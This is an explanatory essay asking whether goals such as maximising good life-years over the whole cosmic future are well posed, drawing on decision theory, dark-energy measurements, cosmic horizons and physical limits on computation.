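# Are goals over the entire cosmic future well posed?

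## What a well-posed goal requires, and the cosmology needed to ask

A goal over the entire cosmic future is an aim whose success depends on everything that will ever happen, anywhere. Several schools of thought imply such goals, though few people would describe their own aims that way. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them, which in principle includes the wellbeing of everyone who will ever exist. Longtermists give great moral weight to the effects of present actions on the far future, often arguing that it could contain a vast number of lives. Writers on artificial agents call what an agent pursues for its own sake its "final goal". If the agent is very capable and has no deadline, this goal may also cover the entire cosmic future. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that physics gives such a goal a definite meaning.

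Consider the goal "maximise the total number of good life-years ever lived", where a good life-year is a year of someone's life that is worth living. Suppose first that the council of a town of 10,000 people adopts this goal but counts only the town's residents over the next century. The total will be roughly a million. If the council can afford either a clinic or a flood wall, and its best estimates are that the clinic would add 30,000 good life-years and the wall 20,000, it should build the clinic. Residents may disagree about what makes a year good, and the estimates are rough, but each option has a number and one number is larger. The clinic would still be the better choice if the estimate for the wall were 5% too low.

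If a goal covers the entire cosmic future instead of one town over a century, there may be no last year at which to stop counting, and there may be infinitely many lives. It is then not obvious that the total is defined, or that one plan can have a larger total than another.

### Four tests for a goal

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed three conditions for calling a mathematical problem well posed. A solution must exist, it must be unique, and it must vary continuously with the data, so that a slight change in the data makes only a slight change in the solution. For example, predicting the temperatures along a metal bar an hour from now is well posed if you know the temperatures now and what happens at the bar's ends. Working out the temperatures an hour ago is not well posed, because heat flow smooths away fine detail. Very different pasts lead to almost the same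 present, so a tiny measurement error can produce a very wrong history.

Hadamard had equations in mind, so applying his conditions to goals requires adapting them and defining three terms. A policy is a plan for what to do in every situation that may arise. Utility is a number measuring how good an outcome is by the goal's standard; in the running example, it is the number of good life-years. The expected value of a policy is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

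For a goal, the requirement that a solution exists becomes two tests: every possible history must have a value (definedness), and some policy must be best (attainment). Uniqueness matters more for the ranking than for the policy, because two equally good plans are not a problem, but the ranking should not depend on the method of counting (comparability). Continuity means that a small change in beliefs about physics should not greatly change the ranking or the best policy (stability). These four tests were devised for this question and are not an established classification in ethics or decision theory.

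A goal is well defined if it assigns a value to every history that physics allows. A goal that adds good life-years and subtracts bad ones fails this test if physics allows a history in which the two alternate forever, because the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles on a value. If the goal only counts good life-years, the running total either levels off or grows past every number. Every history then has a value, provided that "infinite" may count as a value and "good life-year" means something in every history. The remaining difficulty is comparing histories whose totals are infinite.

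Comparability requires that any two available policies can be ranked without an arbitrary convention. Suppose there is an endless row of numbered planets. Policy A produces one good life-year on every odd-numbered planet, and policy B produces one on every even-numbered planet. Both totals are infinite. If we count along the row, neither policy ever leads by more than one life-year. But if we repeatedly count two odd planets and then one even planet, we still reach every planet, and after 300 planets A has 200 life-years to B's 100, with its lead still growing. If we count two even planets for every odd one instead, B leads by the same margin. Counting by date or outwards from home may be the right choice, but either is a convention that needs a defence. Counting by date has a further problem, because relativity leaves it ambiguous which distant events are simultaneous, as Davis (2026) notes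 in *The Expanding Universe* when discussing the conservation of energy.

Even when every policy has a finite value and any two are comparable, there may be no best policy, which is a failure of attainment. For example, a fund might be able to pay for 100 good life-years today and double every century if left alone. Spending it after n centuries buys 100 × 2^n life-years, so waiting another century is always better, but waiting forever buys nothing. Some failures of attainment are harmless. If the payoffs rose through 50, 75 and 87.5 towards a ceiling of 100, an agent could stop at some point and lose very little. The doubling fund has no ceiling, so whenever the agent spends it, some later date would have been better by as large a factor as you like.

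A goal is stable if a small change in beliefs about physics does not overturn its ranking of policies. Suppose a safe policy yields 10^12 (a trillion) good life-years for certain, while a gamble yields 10^40 if the future is enormously long and nothing otherwise. If the probability of the long future is 10^-30, the gamble has an expected value of 10^10 good life-years, and the safe policy is a hundred times better. If the probability is 10^-27, the gamble is ten times better, and no one's beliefs about physics are precise enough to tell these two probabilities apart.

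Every ranking of policies flips at some odds. When two policies are nearly equal in value, a small change in the odds will reorder them, but little is at stake. The example is a problem because an imperceptible change in belief changes the answer by a factor of a thousand. Mathematicians would call this problem ill-conditioned, because the expected value is very sensitive to the probability but still varies continuously with it. If 10^40 were replaced with infinity, the expected value would no longer vary continuously, because any probability above zero would make the gamble infinitely good.

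Mathematicians often repair ill-posed problems by adding assumptions, which they call regularisation. For goals over time, the closest equivalent is discounting, which gives later benefits less weight at a fixed rate. At 1% a year, each year counts for 0.99 times the year before, and the weights 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on add up to exactly 100. Ten billion good life-years every year, forever, then add up to a finite total of one trillion discounted life-years. Discounting also solves the problem of the doubling fund, because waiting a century multiplies the fund's discounted value by about 0.73, so the best plan is to spend at once.

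However, discounting gives a life-year a thousand years away only about 1/23,000 of the weight of a life-year today, so the discounted goal behaves well largely because it gives the cosmic future almost no weight. Total utilitarians can hardly accept this, since their theory counts wellbeing equally whenever it occurs. The discounted total would also still be infinite if the number of good life-years doubled every fifty years without end.

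### The expanding universe and its timetable

Whether endless growth, or even endless survival, is possible is partly a question for cosmology. Cosmologists describe expansion with the scale factor, a(t), which gives the distance between far-apart galaxies at time t as a multiple of their distance today. When it was 1/2, for example, those galaxies were half as far apart as they are now. The scale factor does not apply to things that gravity holds together. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares these to two masses joined by a strong spring on a stretching rubber sheet, where the spring keeps the masses from moving apart as the sheet stretches. The Milky Way and the other galaxies of its Local Group will therefore stay together while everything else recedes.

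How fast the scale factor grows depends on what the universe contains. As space expands, the density of matter falls in proportion to 1/a³. Dark energy is the name for whatever is making the expansion accelerate, and the leading candidate is a cosmological constant, written Λ, whose density never changes. Today matter makes up about 30% of the total energy density and dark energy about 70%, according to Davis, and if dark energy is a cosmological constant, its share can only rise. The expansion began to speed up about 7.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and the universe is now 13.8 billion years old. The standard model predicts that the expansion will eventually become exponential, with lengths doubling every 12 billion years, although recent observations hint that dark energy may vary with time.

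The usual timetable for what happens inside this expanding space comes from Adams and Laughlin's 1997 review *A Dying Universe*. They measured the future in powers of ten and divided it into eras.

| Era | Years after the Big Bang | What is left | Main source of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelliferous | 10^6 to 10^14 | Ordinary stars | Nuclear fusion |
| Degenerate | 10^15 to 10^37 | White dwarfs, neutron stars, brown dwarfs | Proton decay, particle annihilation |
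| Black hole | 10^38 to 10^100 | Black holes | Evaporation of black holes |
| Dark | After 10^100 | Very long-wavelength light, neutrinos, electrons, positrons | Uncertain |

The smallest stars burn for about 10^13 years, roughly a thousand times the present age of the universe, and ordinary star formation stops at about 10^14 years. This leaves mostly stellar remnants, the burnt-out cores of stars, and brown dwarfs, which were too small to ignite. By about 10^19 years, close encounters have thrown most of these out of the galaxy. In Adams and Laughlin's scenario, decaying protons then keep a white dwarf with the mass of the Sun shining at about 400 watts. Black holes outlast the other remnants, but they too lose mass through Hawking radiation, a faint emission of particles that theory predicts but nobody has observed from an actual black hole. Black holes with the mass of a star are gone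 by around 10^65 years, and the largest by around 10^100 years.

Adams and Laughlin wrote their timetable shortly before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and they treated a cosmological constant as one possibility among several. Their dates for stars and remnants still hold up fairly well because they depend mostly on local physics. They also suggested that in a flat universe with no dark energy, ever larger clumps of matter could keep collapsing into new black holes faster than the old ones evaporated, which would supply energy without end. Acceleration rules this out by limiting how large such clumps can grow.

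The other feature is proton decay, which the timetable assumes and no experiment has detected. If protons are stable, the dates for remnants are much later. Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024), in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, argue that the curvature of space-time can separate pairs of short-lived particles even where there is no black hole, so every dense object slowly evaporates. The lifetime scales as density to the power of minus 3/2. They get about 10^68 years for a neutron star, 10^78 for a white dwarf and 10^96 for the giant black hole in the galaxy M87. These figures are meant as upper limits and are not settled. The earlier calculation behind them drew a published comment and a reply, and the effect has no experimental support. If neither proton decay nor this evaporation occurs, white dwarfs could last up to 10^1100 years, according to an estimate that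 Falcke and colleagues cite.

The last white dwarf disappears after about 10^39, 10^78 or 10^1100 years, depending on physics that no one can yet test. The survival of white dwarfs matters less for good life-years than how much usable energy is left and what anyone could do with it. Still, an agent trying to maximise good life-years ever lived would need some view of when the last white dwarf disappears, and the candidate answers differ by more than a thousand powers of ten. The last row of the table, the dark era, has no end date, because time continues even when the universe is nearly empty.

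### Observable, reachable and entire

Space raises a similar problem, because "the universe" can mean at least three regions. The observable universe is everything whose light or other signals have had time to reach Earth. Its edge is now 46.4 billion light-years away, farther than light could have travelled through static space in 13.8 billion years, because the regions that emitted the oldest light have been receding ever since. The reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe, is everything that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, its radius is only 16.5 billion light-years in today's distances. Ord estimates that the observable universe holds about 400 billion galaxies and the reachable universe about 20 billion, so only about one in twenty observable galaxies could ever be influenced from Earth.

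The entire universe is everything that exists. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* concludes that it is much bigger than the observable part, unless we live in what cosmologists call a *small universe*, a space that closes on itself at a scale short enough for observers to see all the way round it. The entire universe may be finite or infinite, and observation gives only limited help in deciding which, because no signal from beyond the horizon has had time to reach us.

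The phrase "ever lived" in the running example, taken at face value, covers the entire universe. If the universe is infinite and life is scattered through it at even a minute average density, the total is infinite and no action can make it larger (philosophers call this infinitarian paralysis). The natural fix is to count only life-years in the reachable region, where actions can make a difference. That is a reasonable goal, but a different one. It also differs between agents, since a civilisation ten billion light-years away would count life-years in a sphere centred on itself. Both spheres shrink every year relative to the galaxies. The fix limits space but not time, so if even one of the region's twenty billion galaxies could support a single good life-year per century forever, the total would be infinite again.

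## Dark energy and whether the future is finite

Whether even one good life-year per century could continue forever depends first on whether time does. In standard cosmology that is mostly a question about dark energy. The connection is the Friedmann equation, which Alexander Friedmann derived from general relativity in 1922. If space has no overall curvature, which fits observations well, the equation is

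H² = (8πG/3)ρ

Here H is the Hubble rate (the fraction by which the scale factor grows per unit of time), G is Newton's constant and ρ is the total energy density. An expanding universe can therefore stop expanding only if ρ falls to zero. Matter and light always contribute positive amounts to ρ, so something else would have to contribute a negative amount that cancels them.

### Four possible fates

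Dark energy's equation of state, w, is the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and it determines how that density changes as the universe expands. If w is constant, the density is proportional to a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the scale factor. For a cosmological constant, w is exactly −1, so the exponent is zero and the density never changes. If w is −0.9, the density falls by 19% each time distances double, and if w is −1.1, it rises by 23%.

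| Dark energy in the long run | What happens to the universe | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Density stays constant (w = −1) | Exponential expansion without end | Infinite |
| Density falls towards zero (constant w above −1) | Slower expansion without end | Infinite |
| Density keeps rising (constant w below −1) | Distances become infinite at a definite date, a "big rip" | Finite |
| Density becomes negative enough to cancel matter | Expansion stops, reverses and ends in a "big crunch" | Finite |

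An infinite entry is correct only if the vacuum never decays. A finite entry limits clock time, but possibly not the amount of computation that could be done during a collapse.

In a rip, dark energy eventually becomes dense enough to pull apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Solving the Friedmann equation with dark energy alone gives the time left as roughly 2/(3|1+w|H₀√Ω), where H₀ is today's Hubble rate and Ω is dark energy's present share of the total density. With 1/H₀ at 14.5 billion years and Ω at 0.7, the rip is about 115 billion years away if w is −1.1 and about 1.2 trillion if w is −1.01.

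The boundary between a finite and an infinite future is therefore w = −1, the value for a cosmological constant, which is also the leading candidate for dark energy. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports −0.988 ± 0.021 from one of its fits that assumed a constant w. This measurement is precise but allows values on both sides of −1, so the time left could be infinite or a few hundred billion years. If the true value is −1, better instruments will not settle the question, because every interval around −1 includes values below it.

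### The evidence that dark energy is changing

Cosmologists estimate w by working out how fast the universe expanded at different times. Type Ia supernovae are exploding white dwarfs with nearly the same peak brightness, so fainter ones are farther away. Baryon acoustic oscillations (BAO) are traces of sound waves in the early universe, which left galaxies slightly more likely to be separated by a particular distance, now about 480 million light-years. Cosmologists use this distance as a ruler and determine its length from the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe.

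To look for change in w, most analyses fit the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a). Since a is 1 today, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ describes how different w was in the past. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

In 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, published measurements of baryon acoustic oscillations (BAO) from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with microwave background data, these measurements differed from the predictions of a cosmological constant by 3.1 sigma (standard deviations). Adding supernovae gave a discrepancy of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue, as Anchordoqui and Lüst (2026) report in their review *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal*. The 4.2 figure used supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey (DES) and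 fell to 3.2 when astronomers recalibrated them. A 3-sigma discrepancy occurs by chance about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want 5 sigma before they announce a discovery.

The full six-year DES analysis adds data on how galaxies cluster and how gravity distorts their images. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combines all the DES data with DESI and the microwave background. It reports w₀ = −0.82 ± 0.05 and wₐ of about −0.63, which is 3.0 sigma from a cosmological constant. The team then left out one kind of data at a time, and the discrepancy ranged from 2.3 sigma without the microwave background to 3.2 sigma without the clustering and distortion data. Without supernovae it was 2.6 sigma, so supernova calibration cannot be the whole explanation. In every case w₀ was above −1 and wₐ was negative, which means that the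 density of dark energy is now falling.

*Supernovae Unite* (2026), released in September, merges the DES supernovae with an older compilation, Pantheon+, into a catalogue of 2,884 supernovae. Combined with BAO and microwave-background data, the catalogue gives w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60, close to the DES values, and the region of allowed values is about 30% smaller than before.

There are still good reasons to doubt that dark energy is changing. Wang and colleagues tried five formulas for w and found a preference for change of between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma, depending on the formula and the supernova catalogue. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, reports that dropping 194 nearby supernovae from a fit to DESI's first-year data removed nearly all the advantage of changing dark energy, although the later DESI data favour change even without supernovae. *Late Time Dynamical Dark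 Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) concludes that the recalibrated DES supernovae do not strongly exclude a cosmological constant. The value of H₀ has also long been disputed, and adding local measurements of it to the fits lowers the preference for changing dark energy to between 1.4 and 2.4 sigma, according to an analysis that Anchordoqui and Lüst cite. Published analyses do not agree on how strong the preference is, as *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) notes.

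Either dark energy is changing or the datasets are slightly inconsistent, and at 3 sigma it is hard to say which. Euclid, a European space telescope, will provide more data, and its cosmology products are due in June 2027.

### Has the acceleration already stopped?

Son and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Progenitor Age-bias in Supernova Cosmology. II*, argued that supernovae from younger stars are fainter even after the usual corrections. Very distant supernovae exploded when the universe was young, so on average they came from younger stars than nearby ones did, and the paper argued that astronomers had mistaken some of their faintness for distance. With their own correction for this effect, and with BAO and microwave-background data added, they found that the universe is not accelerating at present and that the data are inconsistent with a cosmological constant at more than 9 sigma.

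Wiseman, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Still Accelerating*, replied that Son's team had left out the standard correction for host-galaxy mass. With that correction and the usual one for selection effects, the trend of brightness with age shrank from 0.022 magnitudes per billion years to 0.007, which is consistent with zero. They also compared 48 supernovae in galaxy types with old stars to 149 in types with younger stars. If Son's team were right, the two groups should differ by 0.09 to 0.18 magnitudes, but the difference was 0.037 ± 0.020. They argued that Son's team had confused the age of a galaxy with the age of the star that exploded, and so had overstated the age gap between near and distant supernovae by a factor of three to five.

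The dispute continues. *Still non-accelerating* (2026) defends the age effect, at 5.5 sigma in one sample and 4.8 in another, and *Pantheon+ supernovae corrected for progenitor age indicate the universe is decelerating* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. But the rebuttal looks stronger, because the comparison of galaxy types gives almost the same answer with or without the disputed mass correction, and there is strong evidence for dark energy from sources other than supernovae.

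Whether the expansion accelerates has limited bearing on how long the future lasts. With today's mix of matter and dark energy, the universe accelerates if w is below about −0.48. If w rises above that, the expansion slows but need not stop. A flat universe containing only matter, for example, keeps expanding forever at a slowing rate. Only a negative energy density can end the expansion, and measuring today's acceleration cannot show whether one will arise later.

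### Two models that end in collapse

The formula with w₀ and wₐ cannot be used to predict a crunch either. It implies a dark energy density equal to today's density multiplied by an exponential, which is always positive, so no values of w₀ and wₐ can produce a crunch in a flat universe. If we extend the DES values into the future, w passes zero when distances are 2.3 times today's, dark energy fades away, and the expansion goes on forever. But the formula is only a convenient summary of the past, and there is no reason to trust it beyond today.

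A forecast needs a model of what dark energy is. The most common model is quintessence, a field that fills space and whose value, φ, can change with time. Its potential, V(φ), is its energy density when φ isn't changing. The field behaves like a ball on a hillside, and the expansion of the universe acts as friction. Its energy density is ½φ̇² + V and its pressure is ½φ̇² − V, where φ̇ is the rate at which φ changes. While friction holds φ still, the ratio of pressure to energy density, w, is −1 and the field acts like a cosmological constant, but w rises once φ starts to change.

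The universe's fate depends on the minimum value of the dark energy field's potential energy. If the minimum is positive, the expansion becomes exponential again. If it is zero, the expansion slows forever. If it is negative, the total density eventually reaches zero and the universe collapses.

*The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) combines a cosmological constant, which may be negative, with an ultralight axion, a hypothetical particle whose field has a cosine-shaped potential. In the best fit, the axion field's energy density is 2.33 times the total density of the universe today and the cosmological constant contributes −1.61 times, which together give the observed dark energy density of 0.72 times the total. The axion's energy thins out as the universe expands, but the negative constant stays the same, so the expansion stops about 11 billion years from now. The universe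 then collapses, ending in a crunch about 20 billion years from now, at an age of 33.3 billion years.

This date changes to 40.3 billion years if we use the average values of the parameters instead of the best-fitting ones, with the same model and data. Suppose the goal is to maximise good life-years and life can continue until the crunch. Policy A produces ten billion good life-years every year from now on. Policy B produces nothing for 25 billion years and then a trillion every year. If the universe ends at an age of 33.3 billion years, A produces about 2 × 10^20 good life-years and B produces none. If it ends at 40.3 billion years, B produces 1.5 × 10^21, more than five times as many as A. The goal therefore fails the stability test even though every total is finite.

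The uncertainty is much wider than these two dates. The average value of the cosmological constant's contribution is −0.69, but the error bar reaches zero, and at zero the universe never collapses. Luu and colleagues also derive a simplified formula in which the lifespan grows without limit as the constant approaches zero from below. It gives about 31 billion years for a contribution of −1.61, 308 billion for −0.01 and 3 trillion for −0.0001.

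They also had to fit positive and negative constants separately, because their search algorithm kept getting stuck at the ordinary positive value of about 0.7. They report that negative constants fit better, but their figure of 33.3 billion years assumes a negative constant. The fit predates the recalibration of the DES supernovae.

The other model has a potential shaped like that of the Higgs field, with a hilltop at φ = 0 and a valley on either side. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted it to DESI, microwave-background and supernova data and found a 93.8% probability that the valley floor is below zero, in which case the universe will eventually collapse. In most of these cases (81.6% of the total) the potential is already negative today, but matter and the field's kinetic energy keep the total density positive. They give no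 date for the collapse.

The best-fitting version of the model, however, belongs to the other 6.2%, where the universe expands forever. Collapse still comes out as more probable because of the priors, the ranges of parameter values that the analysis allows before it takes the data into account. The parameter v is the distance in φ from the hilltop to the valley floor, and the floor lies lower as v increases. The prior spreads v evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 0.00001 to 100 in units of the Planck mass. The data require v to be at least about 0.08 but set no upper limit, and nearly all values between 0.08 and 100 put the floor below zero. If the prior had stopped at 0.1 instead of 100, the probability of collapse would probably have been much lower.

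The field's mass causes a similar problem, since its best-fitting value is almost at the edge of the allowed range. The best fit also needs the field to start only about 10^−46 Planck masses from the hilltop, which Gialamas does not explain.

Potentials with other shapes lead to different futures. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (Ngo, 2026) finds a crunch at about 35 billion years for a hilltop potential with no minimum. In all these models, the data constrain the part of the potential that the field has already crossed, while the fate of the universe depends on the part it has not reached.

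### Can quantum gravity fill in the missing part?

A deeper theory might limit the shape of the unseen part of the potential. String theorists call theories that look consistent but cannot be combined with quantum gravity the "swampland", and they have proposed several conjectures about which theories belong there. According to the de Sitter conjecture, wherever V is positive it must either slope steeply, with |V′|/V at least about 1 in Planck units, or curve downwards as at a hilltop, with −V″/V at least about 1. A valley with a floor above zero meets neither condition, so the conjecture rules out a positive cosmological constant.

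The trans-Planckian censorship conjecture would limit how long the universe can expand at a constant rate H. The conjecture is that expansion can never stretch anything that began smaller than the Planck length until it is larger than the Hubble radius. The Planck length is the scale below which physicists expect general relativity to fail, and the Hubble radius is the distance light travels in a time 1/H. If so, the scale factor cannot grow by more than a factor of M/H, where M is the Planck mass, and expansion at constant H can last at most (1/H) ln(M/H).

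With today's cosmological constant, 1/H will settle at about 17 billion years and M/H at about 2 × 10^60, which has a natural logarithm of 139. The exponential phase could then last at most 2.4 trillion years (about 200 doublings), roughly a quarter of the lifetime of the smallest stars.

If both conjectures are true, they rule out endless exponential expansion but leave open whether the future is finite. Dark energy could fade towards zero, leaving a universe that keeps expanding ever more slowly, or it could fall below zero and cause a crunch.

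These conjectures may also be false. The main evidence for them is that nobody has constructed a fully convincing de Sitter space in string theory, and that the examples physicists can calculate follow a pattern. Anchordoqui and Lüst take this evidence seriously, but failing to find something is weak evidence when the search is so difficult, and string theorists still argue about whether a well-known construction from 2003 works. One can also question the motivation for trans-Planckian censorship. Predictions in physics rarely depend on what happens at far smaller scales, and if newly stretched waves always emerge in their lowest energy state, censorship may be unnecessary.

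The de Sitter conjecture also conflicts with the simplest models of inflation, the burst of rapid expansion that most cosmologists think happened just after the Big Bang. The censorship conjecture implies that gravitational waves from inflation are far too weak for any planned experiment to detect, so a detection would count heavily against that conjecture.

DESI offers only a loose test of censorship. If V falls exponentially, censorship requires |V′|/V to be at least 1.41 at extreme values of the field, whereas the exponential models that best fit the data have a value of about 0.7. Anchordoqui and Lüst point out that the limit is weaker elsewhere, about 0.8 on average, and the data are consistent with that. The weaker limit keeps the conjecture viable but makes it harder to test.

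### Could any data fix the end of the sum?

Suppose astronomers had observed the entire past perfectly and found a potential that fits the observations exactly. The field's motion so far has depended only on the stretch of the potential it has crossed. We could therefore draw two potentials that are identical over that stretch but differ beyond it. One later levels off above zero, and the other drops below zero. Both would fit every observation, but only the universe whose potential drops below zero would end.

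One could reply that all prediction works like this. We expect tomorrow's sunrise without having observed it, and we are right to trust simple laws that fit the past over contrived ones that suddenly change. This is a fair point, and the axion model relies on the same reasoning to give a date for the end of the universe. Its cosine shape ties the unseen part of the potential to the part the field has already crossed. If future surveys confirmed that model and showed that the cosmological constant is clearly negative, it would be reasonable to believe that the universe will end.

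But summing over all time requires much more certainty than predicting a sunrise. A one-in-a-million doubt about the sunrise changes almost nothing, but the same doubt about the model would determine a simple average over the possible fates, because any chance of an infinite total outweighs a finite one.

Observers could do better only if the expansion had already reversed. In a flat universe, H can only decrease, provided that no exotic form of energy has a density and pressure that add up to less than zero. Once H falls below zero, it stays there. Astronomers who found distant galaxies approaching all across the sky could therefore conclude that a crunch was coming and calculate its latest possible date from the density of matter, which could set an upper limit on the sum. No observation could similarly show that the future is infinite, because an expanding universe of any age may still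 reverse later.

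## Horizons: how much can be reached, stored and computed

Even if the expansion never reverses, the total number of good life-years could still be finite. Accelerating expansion limits how much matter anyone can ever reach. It also keeps space from cooling to absolute zero, which sets a minimum energy for computation. Both limits come from the event horizon, the edge of the reachable universe.

### How far light can travel

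In a short time dt, light covers a distance c dt, where c is the speed of light. Space keeps stretching after the light has passed, so we have to divide each piece of the journey by the scale factor a(t), which converts it to today's distances. Adding up the pieces gives the distance to the event horizon:

D = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now until the end of time

*Mathematical Models in Isotropic Cosmology* (2016) uses this integral for a universe with a final moment. If time never ends, D is finite only if a(t) grows fast enough.

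With a cosmological constant, distances eventually double every 12 billion years. Each doubling halves the distance, measured at today's scale, that light covers in a year. Successive 12-billion-year periods therefore contribute in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which have a finite sum. If expansion were exactly exponential at its long-run rate H, this total would be c/H, or 17.3 billion light-years. Ord's figure of 16.5 billion is smaller because matter still makes the expansion rate higher today than it will be in the long run.

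In a flat universe containing only matter, a(t) grows in proportion to t^(2/3) and the integral grows without limit, in proportion to t^(1/3), so light leaving Earth today would eventually reach every galaxy. More generally, if a(t) grows as t^p, the integral converges only if p is greater than 1, which means that the expansion is accelerating. This requires the form of energy that dominates in the long run to have w below −1/3.

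The horizon's current position therefore depends on the entire future of the expansion. If dark energy fades, as it does when we extend the DES values into the future, there is no event horizon and no limit on how many galaxies are reachable.

### The cost of delay

If dark energy is a cosmological constant, about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable every year. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years puts about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, a delay of a billion years 20%, and a delay of ten billion years 80%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group remain reachable.

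Three galaxies pass out of reach each year, which is only one part in five billion of the total, and Ord argues that the proportion is usually what matters. Suppose the number of good life-years is proportional to the number of galaxies settled, and a civilisation setting out now has a 50% chance of success. Waiting ten million years would put 0.2% of the galaxies out of reach, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success to just over 50.1%.

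Traveling faster matters more than leaving early, because volume grows as the cube of distance. Ships that average a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as light can. Making ships 1% faster adds about 3% to the number of reachable galaxies, so it would be worth waiting more than 100 million years for that extra speed.

The reachable region shrinks towards nothing when measured in today's distances, but its radius settles at 17.3 billion light-years in the distances that future observers will measure. Anyone who drifts farther than that from home can never return.

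### The entropy and temperature of the horizon

In the 1970s, Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its horizon's area, measured in units of the Planck length squared. Gary Gibbons and Hawking then extended the formula to the cosmic event horizon. A horizon with a radius of 17.3 billion light-years has an area of 3.4 × 10^53 square metres, and the Planck length squared is 2.6 × 10^-70 square metres, so the entropy is about 3 × 10^122.

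Entropy is the logarithm of the number of states a system can be in. If the formula covers everything inside the horizon, the region has about e^(3 × 10^122) distinguishable states. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound* uses the same area formula and limits the information in the universe to about 10^122 bits. Physicists infer this number from the theory of black holes and still debate what the states are.

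The horizon also has a temperature, ħH/(2πk), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. With a cosmological constant, this is about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin. The microwave background is now at 2.7 kelvin and cools as space expands, but Ord calculates that the cooling will stop after about 1.4 trillion years, when only the horizon's radiation is left.

That radiation is no use as fuel. Krauss and Starkman point out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that it would warm anything colder than itself, but cooling something that far takes more energy than the warming gives back.

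### Limits on storage and computation

Bekenstein also proposed a limit on how much information fits into a sphere of radius R containing energy E. The limit is 2πRE/(ħc). Packing more detail into a fixed space takes more energy, and enough energy would turn the region into a black hole. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, calculate that the Milky Way could store at most 2.5 × 10^106 bits and the reachable universe 8.3 × 10^121. For comparison, turning all the ordinary matter in the galaxy into carbon and storing one bit per atom would give about 10^67 bits. (Elsewhere they give the Milky Way 10^134 bits, which is more than the entropy of the whole cosmic horizon. They seem to have multiplied a limit per unit of area by the galaxy's volume.)

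Energy limits speed as well as storage. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system can perform at most 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule of energy it contains. *Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) uses limits of this kind to show that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang, even if all its matter had been one computer. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* notes that the number of bits rises to about 10^120 if gravity can store information too.

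Lloyd's figure for the number of operations covers only the past. The same joule can keep driving operations for as long as time lasts, so an endless future would allow infinitely many operations. A limit on future computation has to come from something that runs out.

Landauer's principle limits computation. Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. If the temperature never falls to zero, a finite supply of energy allows only finitely many erasures. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, conclude that the information any observer can process is significantly less than the entropy of the horizon. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes the calculation, which divides the accessible energy, 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon, by kT ln 2. If we count only matter, the accessible energy is about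 7 × 10^67 joules, enough for roughly 3 × 10^120 erasures, or 1% of the horizon's entropy.

This estimate is generous, because it treats all matter as fuel. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of matter, and Ord doubts that anyone could use much of either. The hardware would also have to work reliably at 10^-30 kelvin. But the estimate assumes that computers must erase bits, and Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, would not constrain a computer that never erased anything.

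Landauer's principle also seems to imply that waiting would allow more computation. In 500 billion years the cosmic background radiation will be about a trillion times colder than today, so a joule will be enough for about a trillion times as many bit erasures. Ord estimates that one galaxy could then do about as much computing as a billion galaxies that had to send their results before cosmic expansion cut them off. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have disputed the advantage of waiting.

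### Does value have an upper limit?

Sandberg and Manheim use these physical limits to argue that the value at stake in any decision is finite. Each step of their argument requires a separate premise.

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| People can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy | Nothing travels faster than light, and the expansion accelerates forever |
| They can use it for only a finite time | Matter decays, or usable energy runs out |
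| Only finitely many histories are distinguishable | A finite region with finite energy has finitely many states |
| Value has an upper limit | Value depends on physical states, and whoever compares them is a physical system |

For the limit on matter, Sandberg and Manheim put the event horizon at 14.5 billion light-years. This is close to the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light, which people often confuse with the event horizon. The argument holds as long as the horizon's distance is finite.

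Even without a horizon, the matter within reach would grow at most as the cube of time, which exponential growth soon exceeds. At 2% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of 10^860 in 100,000 years, but the Milky Way has only enough mass for about 4 × 10^40 human bodies. Good life-years therefore cannot keep doubling every fifty years, and discounting them at any fixed rate gives a finite total.

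The case for a limit on time is weaker. Sandberg and Manheim expect black holes to evaporate and proton decay to destroy ordinary matter, but protons may be stable. The minimum temperature gives a better reason to expect an end, because a finite energy supply must run out if every year of life uses at least some fixed amount.

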